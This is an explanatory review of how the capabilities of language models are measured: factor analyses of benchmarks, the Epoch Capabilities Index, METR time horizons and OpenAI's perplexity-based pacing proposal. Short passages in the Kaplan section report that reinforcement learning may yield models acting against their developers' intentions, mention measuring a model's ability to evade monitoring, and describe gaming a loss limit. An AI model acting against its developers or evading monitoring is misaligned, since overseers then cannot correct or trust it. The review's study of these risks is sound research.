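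Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models' scores on a more varied set of ten benchmarks, including programming, science questions, long documents and conversations with customers. Parallel analysis still supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. The lowest loading of any benchmark on this factor was 0.77.

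Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In the first, the model completes a grid of patterns. In the second, it searches boxes for hidden tokens while avoiding reopening boxes needlessly. In the third, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' combined score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but their score on the picture version of the pattern test correlated with that average at only 0.09. On the picture version, the open model Qwen3-VL got about 49% right and GPT-5 about 28%, while people average 81%.

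This looks like an ability outside the general factor, but with only ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single-number scale. The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it is roughly an average of the benchmark scores.

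The second component was only borderline significant in the parallel analysis. It had positive weights on benchmarks in which a model does office work, operates a computer or plays the factory-building game *Factorio*, and negative weights on visual tests and the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. The five models with the highest scores on the component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

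The method makes Claudiness, the second component, uncorrelated with the first, so it describes how a model's strengths differ from what its general level would predict. A model with low Claudiness can therefore still be good at office work. GPT-5 had the lowest Claudiness but was much more capable than the version of Claude with the highest.

### Did the general factor shrink?

Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor has already peaked. Krakauer divided models into four periods and ran a separate component analysis for each, using the same four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. The last column below shows the smallest share of the variance that the first component could have had.

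| Period | Models | Share of first component | Smallest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 50% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 25% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 25% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 33% |

The fall to 64% coincides with the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers starting to specialise, after all of them had relied on bigger networks and more text.

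The final figure can't support that account. Three models can differ from their average in only two independent ways, so the first component must account for at least half the variance. With four models, the minimum is a third. Chance also pushes the share well above the minimum. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models, the first component reached 64% about one time in twenty, and with four models it would do so more often. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period has too few models to test.

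The evidence for an earlier decline is better. On five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods. Both figures are far above what shuffled scores produce. But with only seven models in each period, this is weak evidence of a trend, and ageing benchmarks could cause a similar fall. As the best models approach full marks on an old test, the remaining differences between them are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate across tests.

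After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, Krakauer also found that seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that abilities trade off against each other, so that a model might gain knowledge but lose programming ability. But removing the first component can produce negative correlations without any trade-offs. If five tests all correlate equally and there are no trade-offs, removing it leaves every pair correlated at −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

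Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school mathematics and programming at 0.53. These exceptions to the average suggest some narrower abilities beneath the general one.

### Why the figures disagree

The share of variance that the first component explains depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Suppose each test score is a model's ability plus noise, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of ability. Any two tests then correlate at 1/1.25, or 0.8, and the first component of three such tests explains 87% of the variance. Suppose a researcher then samples only models from the top companies, whose abilities are half as spread out. The variance of ability falls to a quarter of its previous value, which equals the variance of the noise. The correlation drops to 0.5 and the share to 67%, although the tests are no noisier than before.

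Ilić and Gignac's sample included models ranging from 100 million weights to more than 100 billion. Krakauer's last period contained four models released within a fairly short time, so the general factor should account for a lower share in that sample even if nothing about AI has changed.

Missing scores are another cause. Krakauer had only 42% of the possible scores, because old models had no scores on the new benchmarks and companies stopped reporting scores on the old ones. The main analysis could use only 19 of the 39 models. Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models. This keeps more models in the sample, but it could inflate the general component, since a model with high scores on other tests gets a high estimate for the missing one. It might also inflate Claudiness if the models most similar to one Claude model are other Claude models.

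Release date can create correlations too. In a primary school, taller children know more words, because both height and vocabulary increase with age. Similarly, nearly any two benchmarks will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models therefore tend to correlate more strongly. To correct for this, Krakauer subtracted the score that each model's release date would predict, and the first component on the five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%. Progress over time explains some of the general factor, but most of it remains among models of the same age.

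Test scores may also rise together because of the training text, which overlaps a great deal from one company to another. A developer that collects more and better text from the internet gets more text on law, history and mathematics at once. Its model will improve on tests in all three subjects even if being good at law does nothing for mathematics. Krakauer notes this possibility, but the release-date correction can't rule it out, because two models released in the same month may have been trained on very different amounts of good text.

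### Is it just size?

Kearns thinks the general factor is mostly a stand-in for a model's size, and therefore calls it illusory. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 groups of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark and found one dominant factor that made up 72% of the variance shared between tests. The number of weights in a model accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns included size in the analysis, three factors replaced the dominant one, making up 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

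This conclusion goes too far. Unlike the original, the three-factor analysis included size and rescaled the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship between ability and performance. When Kearns rescaled the scores without including size, the three factors were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling seems to have split the factor. Including size improved two measures of fit that reward simple explanations, but slightly worsened the others.

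Most of the correlation between tests also remained after controlling for model size. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and 0.48 is about what psychologists find in people.

Another of Kearns's experiments counts against the idea that size is all there is. For each group of puzzles, Kearns tried to predict the top fifth of scores from the rest. Using size alone, the average squared error was 3.56. Using five components extracted from the other puzzles, it was 1.47. If those components were only stand-ins for size, they should have done no better than size itself. (Kearns's own factors did better still, at 1.16, but that improvement could be chance.)

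Ilić and Gignac likewise found that model size accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in their general factor. Most of the gain from added size came below 10 billion parameters.

### From a factor to a trait

A general factor that survives all these corrections would not show that models have a general intelligence. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical fact that scores correlate from the theory that a single capacity in each test-taker makes them correlate. Scores can correlate even when the theory is false, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued about people in 1916.

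If there were 100 unrelated skills and each test drew on a random 80 of them, any two tests would share 64 skills on average, so their scores would correlate at 64/80, or 0.8. The first principal component of three such tests would explain 87% of the variance in their scores, even though the example includes no general ability. Tests of language models might well overlap in this way, since reading a question carefully, following instructions and keeping track of several steps help on nearly every benchmark.

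A general factor also describes differences between models, so it is not a property of any single model. If three models score 20, 50 and 80 on every test, a general factor accounts for all of the variance in their scores. Removing the best and worst models leaves no variance, and therefore no general factor, even though the remaining model's abilities have not changed.

For the same reason, a strong general factor doesn't show that models are good at everything, or even at anything. It can appear just as easily among models that all perform badly, so it isn't evidence of "artificial general intelligence" in the common sense of a machine at human level.

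A general factor doesn't show that a model's abilities are even, either. Factor analysis discards the average score on each test. If every model did 60 points worse at reading clocks than at law, the two tests could still correlate perfectly. All the models in Abdelkarim's IQ study scored zero at counting overlapping shapes, and a factor analysis would have to leave that part of the test out, because a score that never varies can't correlate with anything. Factor analysis can therefore miss the most striking gaps in AI models' abilities, even though it is supposed to justify giving each model a single score.

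Even a real general ability in machines might differ from the human one, because a person and a model can get the same low score for different reasons. In the box-searching test, people made mistakes mostly because they forgot which boxes they had opened. When Haznitrama and colleagues showed them a full record of their moves, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1. The models always had this record, but several still scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's score on that version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words.

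### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only improve a model by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take separate work to improve. Scores still rise together there because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

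Some AI systems have narrow abilities and others have broad ones. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict the next word, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Claudiness is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on models that write software and act on their own, and those models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, such as simulated workplaces for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to buy this data if progress in one area carried over to all the others. But the training might carry over well even though they buy it.

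The answer affects forecasts of AI progress. If the general factor is deep, a breakthrough in mathematics should soon bring improvements in law and medicine. If it is contingent, Epoch expects progress to stay broad only as long as companies can afford to fund it task by task.

Ilić and Gignac also say that their factor may reflect achievement instead of intelligence. They take intelligence to involve solving new problems, and training may have prepared a model for most of its tests. The tests they used can't settle the question, because they mostly measured academic knowledge and included no good measure of reasoning about unfamiliar material. Finding a general factor doesn't settle it either, because achievement can also be general, as when conscientious pupils get good marks in most subjects.

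Modern models partly meet the stricter form of Detterman's challenge, which required a program to attempt new questions without being given algorithms for them. This holds only if developers keep the test questions out of the training data, and the gap between models' scores on public and private puzzles is a reason to doubt that they always do.

An experiment could separate these explanations, but more correlations among the usual benchmarks won't. A developer could train copies of one model on programming alone, then test them on subjects with no obvious connection to programming. The copies would improve at everything if the deep explanation is right, and mainly at programming if the contingent one is. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions did better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on language modelling (−0.50), which hints at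 the contingent explanation. But the models they compared also differed in other ways, so the training may not be the cause.

Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and whose answers haven't leaked, then checking whether it correlates with general capability. Outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data. Tests on which the best models score badly also attract the most attention, which could make low correlations seem more common than they are. The picture puzzles that correlated at 0.09 are a candidate, but that result might only show that models at the time were bad at interpreting images. The low correlation could be attributed to reasoning only if the text version correlated just as weakly with general capability.

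To distinguish achievement from intelligence, researchers could invent a game or a small language after a model's training has ended and measure how fast the model learns it. If models with high general scores also learned faster, that would be evidence against the view that those scores measure achievement. The card-sorting test is similar, since the model has to work out each new rule from feedback. It was part of the combined score that correlated at 0.86 with ordinary benchmarks, which is weak evidence for a general ability. But card sorting is a famous test with only a few possible rules, and a model could have learned about it in training.

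## Single-number scales made for machines

A game invented after a model is trained can show how well the model copes with something new, but the result depends on which game the researchers invent. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter addressed this problem by defining a system's intelligence as its score across every game that a computer could run. The definition doesn't refer to humans or to a population of machines, so it needs no norming.

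### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter start with an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is just a number. A maze fits this description, and so do chess and the stock market. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

π is the agent's policy, the rule that turns everything it has seen so far into its next action. V is the total reward that the policy can expect to earn in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so a single generous game cannot swamp the rest.

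K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. A game with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The sum needs some such weighting because there are infinitely many environments, and it would otherwise have no limit. Legg and Hutter chose this one as a form of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more trust. Hernández-Orallo had used the same measure of complexity in the 1990s to rate number series.

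Under this definition, a narrow program such as a Go player gets a low total because it earns reward in environments that resemble Go but does poorly in the others. Nobody can calculate the total for any interesting agent, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every environment. In a practical version, researchers have to pick a programming language, generate random programs in it and test the agent on those.

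Picking a language causes worse trouble than inconvenience. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game, and that on one machine the maze takes 3 bits and the card game 5. (Real programs would be far longer.) Agent A earns 0.8 in the maze and 0.2 at cards, while agent B earns 0.2 in the maze and 0.8 at cards. Then

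Υ(A) = 0.8/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.106
Υ(B) = 0.2/8 + 0.8/32 = 0.050

A is twice as intelligent as B. On another machine, with built-in instructions for shuffling and dealing, the card game might take 3 bits and the maze 5, and B would be twice as intelligent as A.

Computer scientists usually ignore this dependence because any such machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes a complexity by no more than the length of the translator. A difference of 100 bits hardly matters for the complexity of a long book. But in Legg and Hutter's sum the complexity is an exponent, so the same difference changes a weight by a factor of about 10^30.

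Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that any policy a computer can follow, even pressing the same button forever, can score as close to the maximum as one likes if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. For the button policy, one can design a machine whose shortest program is an environment that gives full reward for pressing that button and none for anything else. They also proved that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine, scores close to the minimum on some other machine.

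More sensible machines than these might agree about most agents, but nobody has a definition of "sensible" that picks out one machine, and the formula doesn't provide one. Legg and Hutter's scores therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language instead of a norm group.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, starts from the benchmarks that already exist. Its makers wanted to compare models released years apart, which have rarely taken the same tests, since developers drop a benchmark once the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which rests on one equation:

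score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter item response model with a whole benchmark in place of a single question.

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1, and one model scores 27% on it while another scores 88%. Since σ(−1) is 27% and σ(2) is 88%, the weaker model is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and the stronger one is two units above, so they are three units apart. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put them only one and a half units apart, because a steep benchmark turns a small difference in capability into a large difference in score.

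Ho and colleagues estimated every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The missing scores do little harm as long as enough models have scores on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks to one another.

The equation uses only the difference between C and D, so the fit would be the same if you added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubled them all and halved the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65.

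For the public index, Epoch AI stretched the scale again so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. As a formula:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

The paper gives the June 2024 version of Sonnet a capability of 1.81, which would make one of the original units worth about 24 points. The anchors produce numbers that look like IQs, and Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because both are meant to measure something broad, which for the index is the general level on which benchmark scores tend to agree. About one person in 2,300 has an IQ of 150, but a score of 150 on the index doesn't indicate rarity, because Epoch AI assigned that score to GPT-5. The index also has no ceiling, unlike IQ norms, which eventually run out.

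In Epoch AI's table of leading models, o3 scores 147, Gemini 3 Pro 153 and GPT-5.2 Pro 155. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, scores 158.6. The uncertainty is a few points in each direction, so GPT-5.2 Pro's range (153.0 to 157.2) overlaps with GPT-5.4 Pro's, which starts at 156.1. Scores also change when new data arrive, even for models with no new results. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.06 in one of Epoch AI's tables and 153.99 in another.

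Among benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the index's equation accounts for 71% of the variation on average, so a single number per model predicts scores fairly well. The errors differ by model family. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models show the reverse pattern. A highly specialised model can get a low score on the index despite being excellent at its speciality.

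Ho and colleagues also suspect that the estimated difficulties of the hardest benchmarks are too high. Nearly every model fails these benchmarks, and scores near zero do little to distinguish a very hard benchmark from an extremely hard one. Developers can also raise their models' scores by training for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards to limit the effect of cherry-picked scores, but these measures don't correct for training aimed at a benchmark.

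### How long a task takes a person

A reader can't tell from a score of 158 on the index what the model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offers a more tangible unit, the time a task takes a human. METR's David Rein explains the method in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP.

METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that range from a few seconds' work to many hours. It times skilled people doing them, or estimates the time where it has no timings. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures:

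P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β is the slope of the curve, and h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

The model fails half of the tasks that take a person 4 hours and 50 minutes, so the figure does not mean that it works for that long or can be relied on for anything a person finishes in an afternoon. If β is 0.4, its chance of success is 60% on tasks half as long and reaches 80% only on tasks of about 26 minutes. Someone who needs the work to be right four times in five would use the 26-minute figure, and even that would be too long for a job where errors are serious.

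In early 2026, METR put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 719 minutes, or about twelve hours. By then the method was running short of long tasks. A horizon is measured well only when the model fails a good number of tasks longer than that horizon, and Opus 4.6 failed few. METR's November 2026 update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

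The fitted curve can also wrongly lower a model's score when its results improve. If one edits METR's data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed, its time horizon falls by about a quarter. This happens because METR fits one slope to all the tasks. Removing unexpected failures on easy tasks makes the whole curve steeper, so it drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

The horizon still depends on a human reference group, though a less obvious one than the 2,020 people behind the WAIS-5. METR found that its own engineers did tasks from METR's software about ten times as fast as the outsiders it had hired as a comparison, so a task that would take an outsider two hours might take an engineer twelve minutes. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a way to check the result, so a horizon of one week would not mean that a model could replace an employee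 for a week.

Still, the time horizon and the ECI agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from their capability estimates to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models, and tested it on the others. It accounted for 85% of the variation, while the typical single benchmark managed 62%. The equation is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-4o, with a capability of 1.77, this gives about 7 minutes, and for GPT-5 about three hours.

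### Perplexity

OpenAI proposed a scale in November 2026 that involves no tasks at all. A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the perplexity is

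perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its losses on them are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. The average is 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which gives a perplexity of 2.8. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.0 gives a perplexity of 2.72, and a loss of 0.9 gives 2.46.

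Prediction is closely related to compression, because a file takes less space when its contents are easier to guess. A million tokens fit into about 179 kilobytes with a loss of 0.99, and about 137 kilobytes with a loss of 0.76. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), regards training better compressors as the main source of progress in AI, and thinks the many other techniques mostly make use of what the compressor has learned.

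Researchers measure the loss at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI measured it on a fixed collection of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

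Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity has the unusual advantage that developers can measure it before the model has been trained to do anything useful or dangerous. It also doesn't hit a ceiling, as exam scores do.

### The bend in OpenAI's curve

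Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of models released since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

Some of this may be older progress that arrived late. The LessWrong user gw points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated ideas and then used computing power it already had.

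The arithmetic gives gw some support. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, an average of 0.04 a year, which is about twice the slow rate rather than seven times it. Averages over a long period can hide a real acceleration, and results from two or three more models would be better evidence of whether the fast rate lasts than more arithmetic on the present thirteen.

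The measurements may be distorted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0 nats on each token of a 300-token code file, for a total of 300 nats. If a new tokenizer cuts the file into 250 longer tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the loss per token rises to 1.2 nats. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve the problem, but companies would also have to agree on which text to use.

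Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that there was little test text.

The loss may have changed course in 2026, but other measures did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note on this discrepancy, which covers both the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. A model with a better grasp of text but less skill at working through a problem at length would have an excellent loss and an unremarkable score on hard tasks. METR says it checked the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

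### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main limitation of pretraining loss as a measure is that it leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. The largest part of this is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives the scores that Kaplan uses, which come from Anthropic's internal capability index. The losses appear in 极客慢生活's Chinese column *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026).

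| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Three of these models have nearly the same loss (0.902 to 0.904), but their capability scores differ by 22 points. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 but a lower capability score, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Across three versions of Claude Sonnet, capability scores rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss.

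This test measures the model just after pretraining, before it has acquired its persona or learned to reason at length.

Kaplan also thinks developers could get around the limit with almost no sacrifice, by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and the model gives each of these such a tiny probability that it adds 50 nats of loss. The average loss then rises by 50/200, or 0.25 nats, which is more than the whole difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and the model that did groundbreaking mathematics.

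Tricks like this make loss a poor target to set for a company that wants to cheat, but they hardly affect its usefulness to an honest researcher. An inspector with access to the model could also catch the crude tricks.

The third drawback is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of simulated environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

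Pachocki had already conceded part of this. Larsen and colleagues list four problems that Pachocki's post acknowledges. Perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, is hard to compare across companies, and has no direct link to tests of what a model can do. The fourth problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so nobody knows how close the best models are to it. It can't be zero, because some text is unpredictable even in principle, such as the name a programmer will give the next variable.

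The two chief scientists therefore disagree less than the headlines about them suggested. Pachocki proposed perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan proposes tracking loss along with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

### Equal steps that may not be equal

Celsius is an interval scale, which means that a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30. Converting to Fahrenheit changes the zero and the unit, but the two rises remain equal. An ordinal scale is weaker because it gives only the order. The finishing order of a race shows who was faster, but the runner in second place may finish a second after the winner and a minute before the runner in third.

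People who ask whether AI progress is accelerating need an interval scale, because they are comparing the sizes of gaps. No one has shown that any of the four scales is an interval scale of capability.

Epoch AI says that its index is linear, so that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The anchors at 130 and 150 are no obstacle to this. The trouble is the S-shaped curve, which decides how far apart two scores are. With the logistic curve and a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% takes two. Another S-shaped curve that statisticians use is

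score = 1 − exp(−exp(x))

On this curve the two steps are 0.79 and 1.12, so the second is only 1.4 times as large as the first. Both curves rank the models in the same order. Real benchmark scores follow an S-shape only roughly, and they give little reason to insist on one curve over the other or to assume that every benchmark follows the same one.

Over the whole history of the index, a different curve would probably change the results only slightly. Changes in the benchmarks are more worrying. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. But benchmark developers had also shifted to mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, where those models excel. Benchmarks published since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. An index that relies increasingly on the new models' best subjects could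 rise faster even if their other abilities improved at the old pace.

Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% in October 2024, but this may not be independent confirmation. METR's shortest tasks are mostly single steps, while its longer ones require many steps in a row, and a small improvement at each step makes a large difference over a long chain. If the long tasks therefore separate models more sharply, the trend would bend upwards as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

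Epoch AI found no acceleration on an index made from the benchmark WeirdML. In WeirdML, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, but the result is equally compatible with an acceleration that comes partly from the choice of tests.

A model with twice the time horizon of another may not be twice as capable. Minutes are a good unit, since ten minutes is twice as long as five, but they measure the length of the tasks, not the capability of the model. In METR's later figures, Opus 4.5's horizon was 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's was 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, the improvement between these two versions (426 minutes) would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone who used both would believe.

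Counting doublings gives a more believable answer. By that measure, Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings ahead of Opus 4.5, a respectable but not extraordinary step. In METR's data, each doubling corresponds to solving about six more tasks in a hundred, so the same results can be described as steady growth in the share of tasks solved or exponential growth in minutes. The exponential growth may reflect how people work more than how AI improves, because the time a person needs for a problem tends to multiply as the problem gets harder.

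Perplexity has the same weakness. A fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.91 and one from 0.76 to 0.68 are equal in nats, but the corresponding falls in perplexity are 0.21 and 0.16. The changes in what the models could do might be very different. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarks that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which losses. Cotra and Denain's factor of seven correctly describes OpenAI's loss, but it doesn't follow that OpenAI's models are becoming capable seven times as fast. The ECI didn't bend along with the loss, which is what one would expect if the two were related by some unknown curve.

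Universal intelligence differs from the other scales. It measures expected reward, so the differences between scores have a definite meaning once someone has fixed the reference machine. But choosing a different reference machine can reverse the order of the scores.

### When order is enough

Many decisions require only the order of models on a scale, not the size of the gaps between them. A buyer choosing between two models wants to know which is better and what each costs. A company that promises to take precautions before training anything more capable than its current best needs only an order and a threshold. Stretching or squeezing the scale would move the threshold with it, and the same models would fall on each side. Kaplan's best objection, that o3 is more capable than GPT-4.5 despite a worse loss, also holds however the numbers are spaced.

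Forecasts can also work without an interval scale of capability, provided that they predict something people can observe. Epoch AI converts each ECI value back into the score it implies on each benchmark, which largely cancels out the effect of the curve assumed in building the index. Epoch AI also reports that, when the index was launched, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 8.6 points above GPT-5, should have a horizon about 3.3 times as long. METR can check that prediction, and if it is wrong, so is the rule, whether or not ECI is an interval scale.

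This seems a good defence of using the scales, but it supports fewer claims than their users tend to make. Ho and colleagues projected that the best capability estimate would grow from about 2.65 to 4.4 by October 2028, with a time horizon of 17 weeks. That projection requires the trend to stay straight on their scale, and the same trend would be curved on another. Past accuracy is the only reason to prefer one scale to another, and their wide plausible range for the time horizon, 2.6 to 30 weeks, suggests that past results can narrow the forecast only so far.

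Single-number scales can rank the same models differently. Perplexity puts GPT-4.5 above o3 because GPT-4.5 is better at predicting text, while Anthropic's index puts o3 higher because o3 is better at solving problems. Both rankings are valid, so which model is more capable depends on which ability is meant.

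## Profiles that compare AI with human faculties

Perplexity and Anthropic's index rank the same models in different orders. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that there is no true order for a better scale to reveal. They reject the common picture of AI progress as a ladder, with narrow programs such as chess computers at the bottom, human-level AI further up and superintelligence at the top.

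Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and a system can be superb in some and useless in others. A chess program can't find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car can't make a legal move on a chessboard held up to its camera. To put both on one scale, someone has to list the kinds of task, weight each one and combine the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if Model X does this and gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different figure. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence has the same problem, because its weights depend on the choice of programming language.

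Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours, and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either. A strange intelligence can make mistakes that no person would, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. Because intelligence isn't a single scale, one such mistake doesn't show that the system is far less intelligent than we are. People fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a being immune to them, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

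### Choosing weights for a purpose

Weights needn't be arbitrary if they suit a job. Suppose system A scores 90 at programming and 30 at reading medical scans, while system B scores 60 and 70. A software company that gives programming 90% of the weight and scans 10% gets 84 for A and 61 for B. A hospital that reverses those weights gets 36 for A and 69 for B. Both rankings are right because each organization has good reasons for its weights.

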